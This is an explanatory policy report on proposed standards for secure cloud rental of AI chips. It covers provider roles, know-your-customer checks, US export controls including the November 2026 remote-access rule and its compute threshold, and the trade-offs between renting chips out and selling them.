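# Standards for secure and trustworthy cloud access to AI chips

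## Renting AI chips through the cloud

Cloud access to AI chips means renting specialised processors that stay in another company's data centre. The customer sends work to them over a network and pays for the time used. Some researchers and officials propose making this the main way companies around the world use advanced chips, under a common international standard for the firms that rent them out. The standard would cover who may rent, how firms check their customers and watch for misuse, and how they protect the chips and the AI models running on them. No such standard was in force in December 2026. The nearest binding rule is a US export regulation of November 2026, and most other measures are proposals or voluntary practices.

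### The chips, and why developers rent them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed to do many multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper processors, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI.

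Training a large model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it again and again while working through a huge body of data, which would take far too long on one such chip. Developers therefore link chips into a cluster and divide the work among them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) described clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators, all in one place, as the norm for the most advanced models. Clusters have grown since. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the US policy institute IAPS, attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute (computing power) to using more chips, and the rest to longer training runs and better chips.

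Running a finished model (inference) also takes large fleets of chips. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and in 2025 it split its compute about evenly between inference and research. By the end of that year it was using the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Both companies own very little of this hardware and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

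Cost is the obvious reason to rent. A cluster requires a large upfront investment, and a company that runs many clusters can spread the expense of land, power, cooling and staff across them. Time may matter as much. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, estimated that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. That estimate is for the data centre's owner, but a developer racing its competitors has a similar reason to rent capacity that already has permits and a grid connection.

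AI chips are usually rented as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer uses the provider's hardware and chooses what software to run on it. When a customer instead buys access to a ready-made model, such as a chatbot, the seller has chosen the software and knows what it is. An IaaS customer could use the same hardware to train a weather model or a cyberweapon. Heim and colleagues therefore use "compute provider" for firms that supply the hardware, and exclude those that only sell access to finished models.

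### The parties to one rental

Suppose a start-up wants to rent 2,000 chips for three months. It signs with a reseller, which rents a large block of capacity from a cloud operator and rents it out in smaller pieces. The cloud operator runs the machines and the software that assigns them to customers, but it leases the chips from an investment company that owns them. A property firm owns the hall where the chips are installed. These roles can also be separate in practice, and Epoch AI accounts for this by defining an AI data centre as buildings with "a shared hardware owner or facility operator".

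Each of these parties knows different things about the chips. The property firm controls the doors, power and cooling, and can tell how much electricity the hall draws, but it has no reason to know whose work the chips are doing. The investment company knows which chips it bought and where it sent them, but may never handle them again.

The cloud operator has the most practical control, since it can grant or revoke access to the machines. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) lists what an operator can normally observe: the number and type of chips in use, the hours of use, and the volume of internet traffic. This information can help the operator tell how a cluster is used, because one serving a model to the public has constant traffic, while one training a model mostly reads data stored nearby. The operator does not ordinarily see the customer's code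 or data. In the invented case, it may not know the start-up exists, because its contract is with the reseller. The reseller knows the start-up's name and collects its payments, but may have no access to the operator's technical records.

A rule that binds only one party can leave gaps. If the law requires only that chip owners keep barred companies from obtaining the chips, an owner can comply fully while a barred company uses them remotely from abroad. If a cloud operator must identify only its direct customers, it doesn't have to find out who is buying access through a reseller. A customer can also split a job among several providers, so that each sees only a part that looks ordinary. Heim and colleagues therefore argue for common reporting formats across providers.

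They also point out that a company using its own chips has no outside customer to check. They would count internal use as well, so that a large technology company could not avoid the rules by declining to call itself a customer. This has some practical importance because the same firm often has several roles. Epoch AI notes that Google owns chips, uses some for its own AI laboratory and rents others out. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, which now rents some of its own capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic.

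### Export controls, model weights and customer checks

An export control is a law requiring government permission, usually a licence, to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to certain users. The US controls on AI chips aim to hamper Chinese developers, who would need thousands of advanced chips for a single large training run. Officials set the limits by technical performance, and manufacturers design chips to stay within them. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) describes how Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800 to avoid the restrictions on sales to China, and how the US government later restricted both. The restrictions still did not cover the much weaker V100. Some chips also get past the controls through diversion, which means passing chips, or access to them, to someone the rules exclude. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median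 estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Renting chips is a separate matter from shipping them, and in 2024 the US government was still only considering limits on renting to Chinese AI developers, according to *Compute North vs. Compute South*.

Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training. They are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Customers who rent chips usually keep these files, along with their training data, in the provider's storage. The Atlantic Council (2026), a US think tank, warned that such material is only as secure as the weakest component around it. It added that newer clouds specialising in AI may lack the mature security operations of the large general ones, and that a shortage of AI chips may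 tempt customers to accept weaker security for quick access.

Know your customer (KYC) is the duty to establish who a customer is, who owns and controls it, and what risk it poses. The practice comes from banking, where banks use it to stop money laundering. For compute, it would mean identifying the legal entity behind an account and, if that entity is a subsidiary, its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, called for US cloud companies to run such checks on foreign customers. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield would limit KYC to direct buyers of large amounts of compute, which would barely affect ordinary users. But "direct" is ambiguous in a market with resellers, and a strict reading would leave out the start-up in the example above.

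### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers, which would act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do between governments and account holders.

As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft. It guards the building, keeps the chips' built-in software up to date and isolates each customer's work from that of others. The customer must also help, for instance by controlling which of its employees can open the files. The authors judged that if both sides do this reasonably well, existing measures would probably stop opportunistic attackers but not patient, well-funded experts.

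As a record keeper, a cloud provider stores basic facts about who used how many chips and when. Providers already collect much of this information for billing. If an AI system later caused serious harm, investigators could use the records to trace who built it.

As a verifier, the cloud provider checks what customers claim. Suppose a law requires developers to report any training run above a certain size, and a customer says it is training several small models instead of one large one. The provider can compare that claim with the pattern of use on its machines. Heim and colleagues thought this would probably be feasible for large jobs. Providers could not confirm finer details, such as which data went into the training, without looking at the customer's code or data.

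The provider acts as an enforcer by withholding compute. It could refuse to start a very large training run until the customer proves it has notified the government, or close the account of a customer that breaks the rules. Closing accounts is easy, and providers already do it. Blocking one model without disrupting the rest of a customer's work is much harder because the provider cannot see what is running.

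In this scheme, reporting to the authorities is a separate obligation from keeping records. A provider might keep records for years and hand them over only in response to a warrant.

The scheme is a sketch, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge. They note that reporting duties could invite misuse or government overreach, and they leave the legal questions of applying the scheme across borders largely unexplored, which is a large omission for an international standard. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield warn more bluntly that the same powers could expose commercial secrets or entrench authoritarian governments. To reduce these risks, they propose excluding small-scale computing and building in safeguards such as judicial review.

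### Who supplies the compute, and where it is

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that does not cover every owner. US law alone therefore already reaches the owners of most AI compute. The 71% is not their share of the rental market, because Meta and Google keep much of their compute for themselves.

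Spending figures come closer to measuring rental, but they cover all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary storage and web hosting. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of this worldwide spending in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which reports data from Synergy Research Group. Cloud companies that specialize in AI are much smaller but growing fast. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave, which had almost no cloud revenue two years earlier, was taking in more than $1.5 billion a quarter by the end of 2025 and had entered the top ten. That is a little over 1% of the market. A standard that applied only to the biggest firms would cover most of the compute but miss the newer companies whose security worried the Atlantic Council.

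Customers are less concentrated than suppliers. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI laboratories, so a provider's checks would have to identify a few very large users among many others.

Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% is in China (including chips that China makes itself), and roughly 18% is elsewhere. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China's share is larger by chip count, at about 18%, because it relies more on less powerful chips.

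Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large AI data centres were running or under construction in July 2026, only three of them in China.

These figures cover where the chips are, but customers can rent them from almost anywhere. Location still matters to regulators because, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out, a government can enforce its rules far more easily on a building in its own territory than on one abroad. Their October 2023 census of six large cloud companies, now out of date in its details, found cloud sites in only 39 countries, nine of which offered none of the AI chips it counted. Most governments therefore had no site with these chips in their own territory to inspect and would have had to rely on someone else's inspection.

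### Laws, standards, certificates and licence conditions

People often use the word "standard" for several kinds of instrument. A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and a government can punish those who break it. A technical standard describes in detail how to do something, such as encrypt stored files. It is binding only if a law or a contract requires people to follow it. A certificate is an independent assessor's statement that a company met a particular standard when the assessor examined it. A licence condition is something a company must do to keep the government's permission to buy or export something.

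US law requires companies to keep arms-related data away from foreign persons, but Heim and colleagues note that no formal certification exists for cloud providers that hold such data. Many providers choose to undergo an audit by an assessor approved under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for the cloud services it buys. Passing this audit does not prove that a provider has obeyed the law.

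The proposed standard for AI chips would draw on all four instruments. National laws would define which providers and customers it covers, and a technical standard would set the detailed security requirements. Foreign governments and customers could rely on certificates instead of inspecting every site themselves. Licence conditions would provide much of the pressure to comply, since a government that controls chip exports can refuse to let chips go to an uncertified data centre.

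## Choosing between renting out chips and selling them

Before a government attaches conditions to a chip export, it has to decide whether the foreign customer will buy and install the chips or rent chips that stay under a provider's control. Supporters of renting argue that a provider can keep monitoring its customer and stop the service later, whereas a seller gives up that power on delivery. This argument holds only for providers that check their customers. Some foreign governments also see the provider's power to stop the service as a reason to buy chips instead of rent them.

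### Sold chips and rented compute on four counts

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), written for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, compares renting out chips with selling them, starting with control over which countries can use them. A seller decides where chips go first but has no direct control over where the buyer sends them afterwards, though the government can punish an illegal re-export if it finds one. A cloud provider can turn away customers from a particular country for as long as it runs the service.

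A chip seller checks its buyer once, but a cloud provider can repeat its checks on the end user, the company that uses the chips, and suspend a customer that fails.

A seller learns nothing about how its chips are used after delivery, while a cloud provider knows how much compute each customer uses because it bills for it. Heim and Egan wanted identity checks on any customer whose use reached 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a very large training run in Executive Order 14110. Reaching that threshold within 60 days would have taken about 48,000 H100 chips and at least $350 million at 2023 rental prices, so a provider would be unlikely to miss it. But the amount of compute shows only a project's size, and Heim and Egan concede that a provider may struggle to verify a customer's stated purpose.

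The last difference between renting and selling is the power to change or stop access. Rented access expires, and the provider can end it early. Sold chips keep working whatever the seller's government later decides, and a buyer can combine several purchases that are each harmless alone into one large cluster.

Most of these advantages depend on the provider's checks. Blocking a country works only if the provider can detect shell companies and disguised internet addresses. Controlling who the end users are depends entirely on know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Billing records already show how much computing a customer uses, unless the customer splits its work among several accounts or providers. A provider can always shut off an account, but it has to know which one to shut off.

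The comparison also needs some updating. Heim and Egan wrote that sellers had no control over how chips were used after export "at this stage", but expected that mechanisms built into chips might change this. Nvidia has since introduced location verification on its Blackwell chips, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. Licence terms can also impose a cloud provider's duties on a buyer. In November 2026 the US agreed to authorise up to 100,000 advanced chips for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, in a deal with requirements on physical access, remote access and KYC, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). BIS is to monitor compliance. If Qatar broke the terms, the US could withhold the next shipment, but the announcement mentions no way to turn off chips already delivered.

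### The case for exporting cloud access

In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Egan (2025) argues that the United States should keep the most advanced training at home and in its closest allies while supplying partners elsewhere with smaller amounts of compute. Egan worries that a mostly restrictive policy alienates allies and encourages them to look for other suppliers. Good access to American AI applications might reduce their desire for frontier-scale compute of their own.

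This case for supplying compute abroad does not depend on renting out the chips. Egan also supports continued work on large data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards, after a May 2025 agreement under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

IFP argues for renting in particular in a December 2025 response to the Commerce Department. A provider can often serve a new country from data centres it already has, while a new data centre can take years to build. The provider can add capacity as demand grows, and it keeps earning from subscriptions. Customers also use the provider's software, so a Chinese competitor would have to replace that as well as the chips. For countries that are not close US allies, IFP adds the security argument, largely the same as Heim and Egan's, that an American operator can identify customers, keep basic usage records and revoke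 access.

IFP wanted the government to apply this reasoning to the American AI Exports Program. President Trump created the program in July 2025 through Executive Order 14320 to promote packages of American hardware, data systems, models, security and applications to foreign buyers. The order mentioned cloud services but did not specify whether an American company could take part by running the chips itself and selling access. IFP asked officials to count such services as exports and preferably give them priority.

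The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists cloud services in the hardware layer alongside chips and servers, and accepts "products or services" in every layer, so US-operated cloud services are eligible. Applicants must explain who will own and operate the infrastructure, including any cloud arrangement. None of the considerations the agency lists for choosing packages favours renting over selling. Applicants describe their own security measures and the American or comparable standards these would meet, which is a looser requirement than the fixed baseline IFP recommended for exports that give foreign countries direct access to large amounts of compute.

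By July 2026 the program had received 78 applications, three times the number officials expected (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). The Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages in November. One of them, from Salesforce, runs on the company's own cloud system (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). (The US government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, and renamed the program to match.) Chosen packages get diplomatic support, faster export reviews and referrals for federal financing, but they are not guaranteed a licence. Since November 30 companies have also been able to apply for single deals without offering every layer, which should suit a firm that only rents out compute.

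The AI exports program may have little effect. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The warning applies well to cloud services because, by IFP's count, American companies already operated more than a quarter of the AI data centres outside the United States in 2025.

### Chinese companies as customers

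Chinese companies have rented chips they could not buy, which is the most awkward fact for supporters of renting. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) collects the main cases. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. All this was legal when Tan wrote in May 2026, but the November rule has since restricted it.

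Tan mentions the reply that INF Tech had enough chips to adapt an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That may be right about INF Tech, but this argument from scale is less convincing for Tencent, and still less for all the rentals together.

A better reply is that the cases count heavily against renting without checks but do not favour selling. Tencent's provider was Japanese, so somebody had first exported the chips to Japan or sold them there. A country that sells chips abroad without conditions therefore also allows unchecked renting, by companies it may not regulate. Tan points out that BIS could have set terms on remote use when it licensed chip exports, but had not done so.

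A provider can end a rental, but it cannot take back a model that the customer has already trained and copied. Smuggled chips are worse in one respect, because whoever has them can also train the next model. Even so, the power to cut off a customer is of little use if a government waits until the important training run is over.

Some people argued for waiting before restricting cloud access, though the US government has now decided that it waited long enough. Heim and Egan advised against a blanket ban in 2023 because they thought existing models had not yet shown serious national security risks. They would have denied large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions, and monitored the rest. Tan reports a related argument that Washington can use cloud restrictions as leverage only once, and that using them early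 would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips.

### Surveillance and dependence

Foreign customers, by contrast, worry that the provider and its government will have too much power over them. Tan notes that US law lets the government collect intelligence from American cloud providers on foreigners outside the country, which is a possible reason to keep renting to Chinese companies. The same law could give a Brazilian or Indonesian ministry a reason to keep its records off an American cloud.

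IFP proposes putting the data centre in the customer's country and using confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while the chip works on it. A local site can satisfy laws against sending data abroad, and the host government can inspect it. Encryption protects the data from the company running the machines, but it also reduces the end-use control that Heim and Egan wanted, though they thought billing records and similar measurements would be enough to spot large training runs.

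Neither measure deals with dependence. In IFP's plan, the American company still decides how much capacity the customer gets and whether the service continues. IFP lists "long-term dependence on American infrastructure" as a commercial attraction of cloud exports, though it also says most countries want American technology without American dependency. It advises officials to stop talking about "dominance" when they are abroad. This may help a little, but only a little, because foreign governments can also read what IFP writes for Washington.

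Buying chips reduces the dependence but does not end it. The owner controls the chips it has, but it will need newer ones in a few years, and most of those will probably come from American companies too.

### How quickly access can disappear

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and by shortly after midnight Kahn (2026) had reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company was shutting off both models for everyone. Officials had told Anthropic that they knew of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and would draw similar capabilities out of competing models. Access returned on July 1.

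The order concerned finished models, which customers use over a network, so it is only indirect evidence about rented chips. But cutting off access to rented chips would work similarly, since in both cases a company controls the machines and can refuse a request. Restricting access to the models took an evening, so Heim and Egan's claim that a government can restrict remote access quickly looks right.

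It was also crude. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown, but Anthropic cut off its American customers as well to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, concluded that AI companies and their customers should consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Ordinary KYC for compute would not have solved this, because it identifies the company behind an account, while the order applied to individuals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A provider can limit a cutoff to the customers an order covers if its records use the same categories as the order.

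For foreign customers, the lack of explanation may matter more than the speed. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser whom Kahn quotes, found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system for AI models, run under a framework that the government had not published by October. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it allowed companies to share them with foreign governments. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cites two unnamed sources who said that the administration was choosing which companies got new models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

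A government considering rented American compute for its hospitals would want to know how likely another order like the one in June is, but it has almost nothing to base an estimate on. Published rules that state the grounds for such orders and provide some notice would help. It is hard to say how much the June order reduced trust, because the evidence consists of reactions from commentators and lawyers, with no survey of foreign buyers or count of cancelled contracts. Qatar was willing to sign five months later, though it also secured chips for its own company.

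A country that owned chips in its own data centre would still have lost access to Fable in June along with everyone else, because the model ran on machines that Anthropic controlled. The order would not have applied to a customer renting chips to run an openly published model. A country that fears being cut off therefore has to consider its access to models as well as chips.

### Few providers, and other suppliers

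Steering the world towards rented compute would also give more power to the few American companies that already hold most AI compute. Heim and Egan see an advantage here, because US checks on US providers would reach much of the world's rented compute at once. That advantage matters to regulators but does little to reassure a customer worried about outages or political pressure. The exports program makes a small concession by allowing a foreign company, in exceptional cases, to be the main supplier of hardware and cloud services in a package for its home country. Buying chips spreads out control over their use, but the buyer still faces a concentrated group of American vendors.

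If access comes with too many conditions, customers may look elsewhere. Heim and Egan warn that a blanket ban on Chinese customers would send business to countries with laxer rules, and that American providers might move their overseas data centres into foreign ownership if they faced stricter rules than everyone else. Tan adds that the cost of checking customers could lead data centres in Southeast Asia to choose Chinese chips.

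Few Chinese chips are available for now. IFP cites estimates that China made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, too few for its own needs, and puts American vendors' output at around 11 million. It thinks China would struggle to supply both its own market and exports even if production rose tenfold. This shortage is a good reason to doubt that Chinese chips could fill large data centres abroad, but it matters less for small buyers, who need few chips. Chinese companies already sell ready-made boxes containing hardware, software and openly published models, and Huawei and iFlytek advertise one of them for sale in nearly 70 countries.

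In the longer term, Heim and Egan propose that the main countries with data centres adopt the same checks, beginning with partners such as the UK, the EU, Japan and Singapore. Customers who object to being identified would then have fewer places to go, and providers that identify them would lose less business. Tencent's deal in Japan suggests that allies matter at least as much as countries with lax rules, which is probably the strongest argument for making the standard international.

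### Three arrangements for one country

A government choosing for its own country has at least three options, and the differences between them go beyond who owns the chips.

| | Buying chips | Renting from a foreign-run local data centre | Renting from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to start** | Can take years if there is no data centre | Short if a site exists, possibly years if not | Usually shortest |
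| **Who admits users** | The local owner, within any licence terms | The foreign operator | The foreign operator |
| **Where the data is** | In the country | In the country | Abroad |
| **If the supplier's government ends access** | Existing chips keep working, but new ones stop coming | The service can stop | The service can stop |
| **Main risk for the supplier's government** | The owner passes on chips or access | The host government interferes with the site | Customers hide who they are |

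A middle-income country may want compute for its start-ups, hospitals and emergency services. Nobody knows how much the start-ups will need, so it makes sense for them to rent from abroad. Building a data centre before demand is clear is risky. Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya in May 2024, but construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly for lack of demand. IFP recommends serving such markets from existing sites until a local one is worth building.

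The hospitals may not be allowed to send patient records abroad. They could use a foreign-run data centre inside the country, if there is one, but IFP found that only 33 countries had any public cloud AI capacity in mid-2025. Even with a local data centre, an American operator would have to obey an American order to stop serving a customer, so the hospitals would need a plan for losing the service.

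For its emergency services, which cannot take that risk, the country might buy a few chips and run an openly published model on them. This would be expensive for the amount of computing it provides. The country would also need staff to secure the machines, and if it rented out spare capacity, it would become a compute provider with customers to check. IFP favors light restrictions on such small purchases.

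US law favours renting out chips from local data centres under American control, rather than selling them to local companies. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An Indonesian company that wants to buy chips therefore has to wait for a licence, while an American company can bring the same chips into Indonesia without one and rent them out.

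Qatar's deal combines two of the arrangements. It allows 100,000 chips for QAI and up to 200,000 more for data centres that American companies will operate in Qatar. If the US government later ordered those companies to stop serving Qatari customers, Qatar could lose the use of two-thirds of the chips and keep the third that its own company runs.

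## Deciding which data centres, customers and uses are covered

Whoever writes a standard has to choose how much compute brings a rental under it, which customers it covers, and whether some uses are harmless enough to leave out. Covering every rented chip would make providers investigate students and two-person start-ups, while a standard limited to giant clusters would miss a company that rents several smaller ones. The writers also have to choose a unit of measurement, because the same rental can exceed a limit on installed chips but not a limit on the arithmetic they perform, or the reverse.

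The US rule of November 2026 is the most useful case because companies already have to follow it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it as an interim final rule on November 19, and it took effect that day. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may then revise the text. Like the renamed exports program, the rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following Executive Order 14434. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips.

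### What § 744.24 requires

The central provision is a new section of the US export regulations, § 744.24. It requires a company to get a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of compute to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the requirement is not a ban.

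Suppose a Japanese cloud company orders 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips to rent to a start-up in Shanghai. An exporter that knows this needs a licence. If the cloud company plans to rent the chips to Japanese banks instead, § 744.24 does not apply. But if the banks leave a year later and the start-up takes their place, the cloud company itself needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that this licence requirement applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. A second-hand buyer of the chips takes on the same duty.

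American law can reach a Japanese company renting out chips made in a Taiwanese factory because the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps the worldwide scope of this provision for advanced chips. US controls normally stop applying to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts are a small enough share of its value. Under the November rule, a company cannot use this exemption for a server when it knows of a use that § 744.24 restricts.

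In these regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials may also infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out, so an exporter can't protect itself by asking no questions. An exporter still has some protection if a buyer deceives it with good forgeries. This is fair to honest sellers, but it means the rules rely heavily on the quality of their checks.

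The headquarters test is older than the rule. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces it to November 17, 2023, when it began to apply to chip shipments, including those to subsidiaries outside the listed countries. Some exporters had become unsure whether it still applied, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed on May 31 that it did. An exporter therefore already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan. The test did not cover sending the same chips to a Japanese company that rented them to the Chinese one, and § 744.24 is meant to change that for large rentals.

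The main attraction of the headquarters test is that a customer's headquarters are easier to verify than its intentions, but the test is a rough guide to risk. It treats a Chinese hospital chain the same as a Chinese weapons laboratory, and it may miss a company that moves its headquarters and its parent company from Beijing to Singapore. It would also be hard to include in an international standard that China might one day join. A standard with wider membership would probably need to list risky organisations or activities instead of countries.

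### How many chips reach the threshold

The rule defines a large amount of compute as more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's power. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can in theory perform each second. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being processed. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one but takes more work to process. Manufacturers' data sheets usually count the multiplication and the addition separately already, so one can then multiply the advertised speed by the bit length without doubling it. Some advertised speeds assume that the chip can skip zeros in the data, and these must first be reduced to the speed without skipping. If different bit lengths give different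 results, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 chips reach the threshold. The newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000, so 334 chips exceed the threshold.

Both of the best-known Chinese rentals are well above this threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s total 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. INF Tech's roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips total about seven times the threshold if each is as powerful as a B200. BIS has set the threshold so low that arguing INF Tech had too few chips for a frontier model no longer helps.

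How low becomes clearer from the time a large training run would take. Chips in training spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their theoretical speed. The calculation for 760 H100s is then:

- 760 chips × 989 trillion operations × 40% = about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second
- 10²⁵ operations ÷ 3 × 10¹⁷ a second = about 33 million seconds, or 13 months
- 10²⁶ operations would take ten times as long, which is over 10 years

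The answer is the same for 334 B200s, because each chip is faster but fewer of them fit under the threshold. Nobody would train a frontier model this way, but BIS's explanation of the rule also covers running advanced models. A few hundred chips can run a capable model or adapt one that somebody else has published.

A training run takes less time if the developer uses less precise numbers. A chip can usually perform twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, but its TPP is the same for both. A developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek largely did for its V3 model, could complete 10²⁵ operations in about six months on the same chips. A fixed TPP threshold therefore permits more operations as developers learn to train with less precise numbers.

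The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also uses TPP to classify individual chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which concerns licences for sales to China, has a ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip, high enough to include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The V100, at about 2,000 TPP, is too weak to be on the control list, so a data centre could install 10,000 V100s for a Chinese customer and stay outside § 744.24, despite having far more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. This gap is small because V100s use a lot of electricity for the work they do.

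### Whose chips to add together

The threshold applies to compute provided to covered customers, so a huge data centre with one small Chinese customer can remain below it. It is less clear whether the compute of several such customers is added together. Suppose three unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 150 B200s at the same site. Each has 5.4 million TPP, less than half the threshold, but together they have 16.2 million.

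BIS's explanation supports either way of counting. It refers in one place to access for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, which suggests a separate count for each customer, and elsewhere to "companies", which suggests a single total. Law firms' summaries differ in the same way. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, uses "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary uses "companies" and lists how to add up compute as a key issue for comments.

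If each customer has its own allowance, a provider could rent 250 B200s to each of 40 Chinese companies, or 10,000 chips in total, without a licence. If they share one allowance, the second company would already exceed it, and each customer's access would depend on how much the others were renting. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the compute they provide to covered customers from the rest, which makes most sense if the allowance is shared. That is weak evidence for the stricter reading, but a provider that wants to be safe should add all its covered customers together.

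The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was clearer on this point. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that the rule limited TPP per receiving company per calendar year. An international standard should be equally explicit. Counting per customer is simpler to administer and fits a standard meant to address what one developer could build. A total across customers makes more sense if the concern is how much compute a whole country can obtain, which appears to be closer to BIS's aim.

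The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data so that they operate as one. If a provider serves a Chinese customer with 200 B200s in Osaka and another 200 in Seoul, each site is below the threshold but their total is above it. The provider needs a licence if the sites are linked, but may not need one if it runs them separately.

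Counting linked sites together is sensible, because otherwise providers could avoid coverage by splitting a large cluster among several small buildings. The rule probably burdens large general cloud companies most, since they usually run their sites as one network. It is easier on smaller firms with isolated sites and on customers that divide their work among unrelated providers.

### The exception for recommender systems

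The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which select the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media user sees next. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Without the exemption, large Chinese retailers and social media companies might have had to close ordinary services in countries where they have millions of users.

Recommender systems run on the same chips as language models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, clearly needs recommender systems and has also trained language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and reassign some of them to a language model overnight, without a new delivery or contract. The provider might see no change in how busy the chips are.

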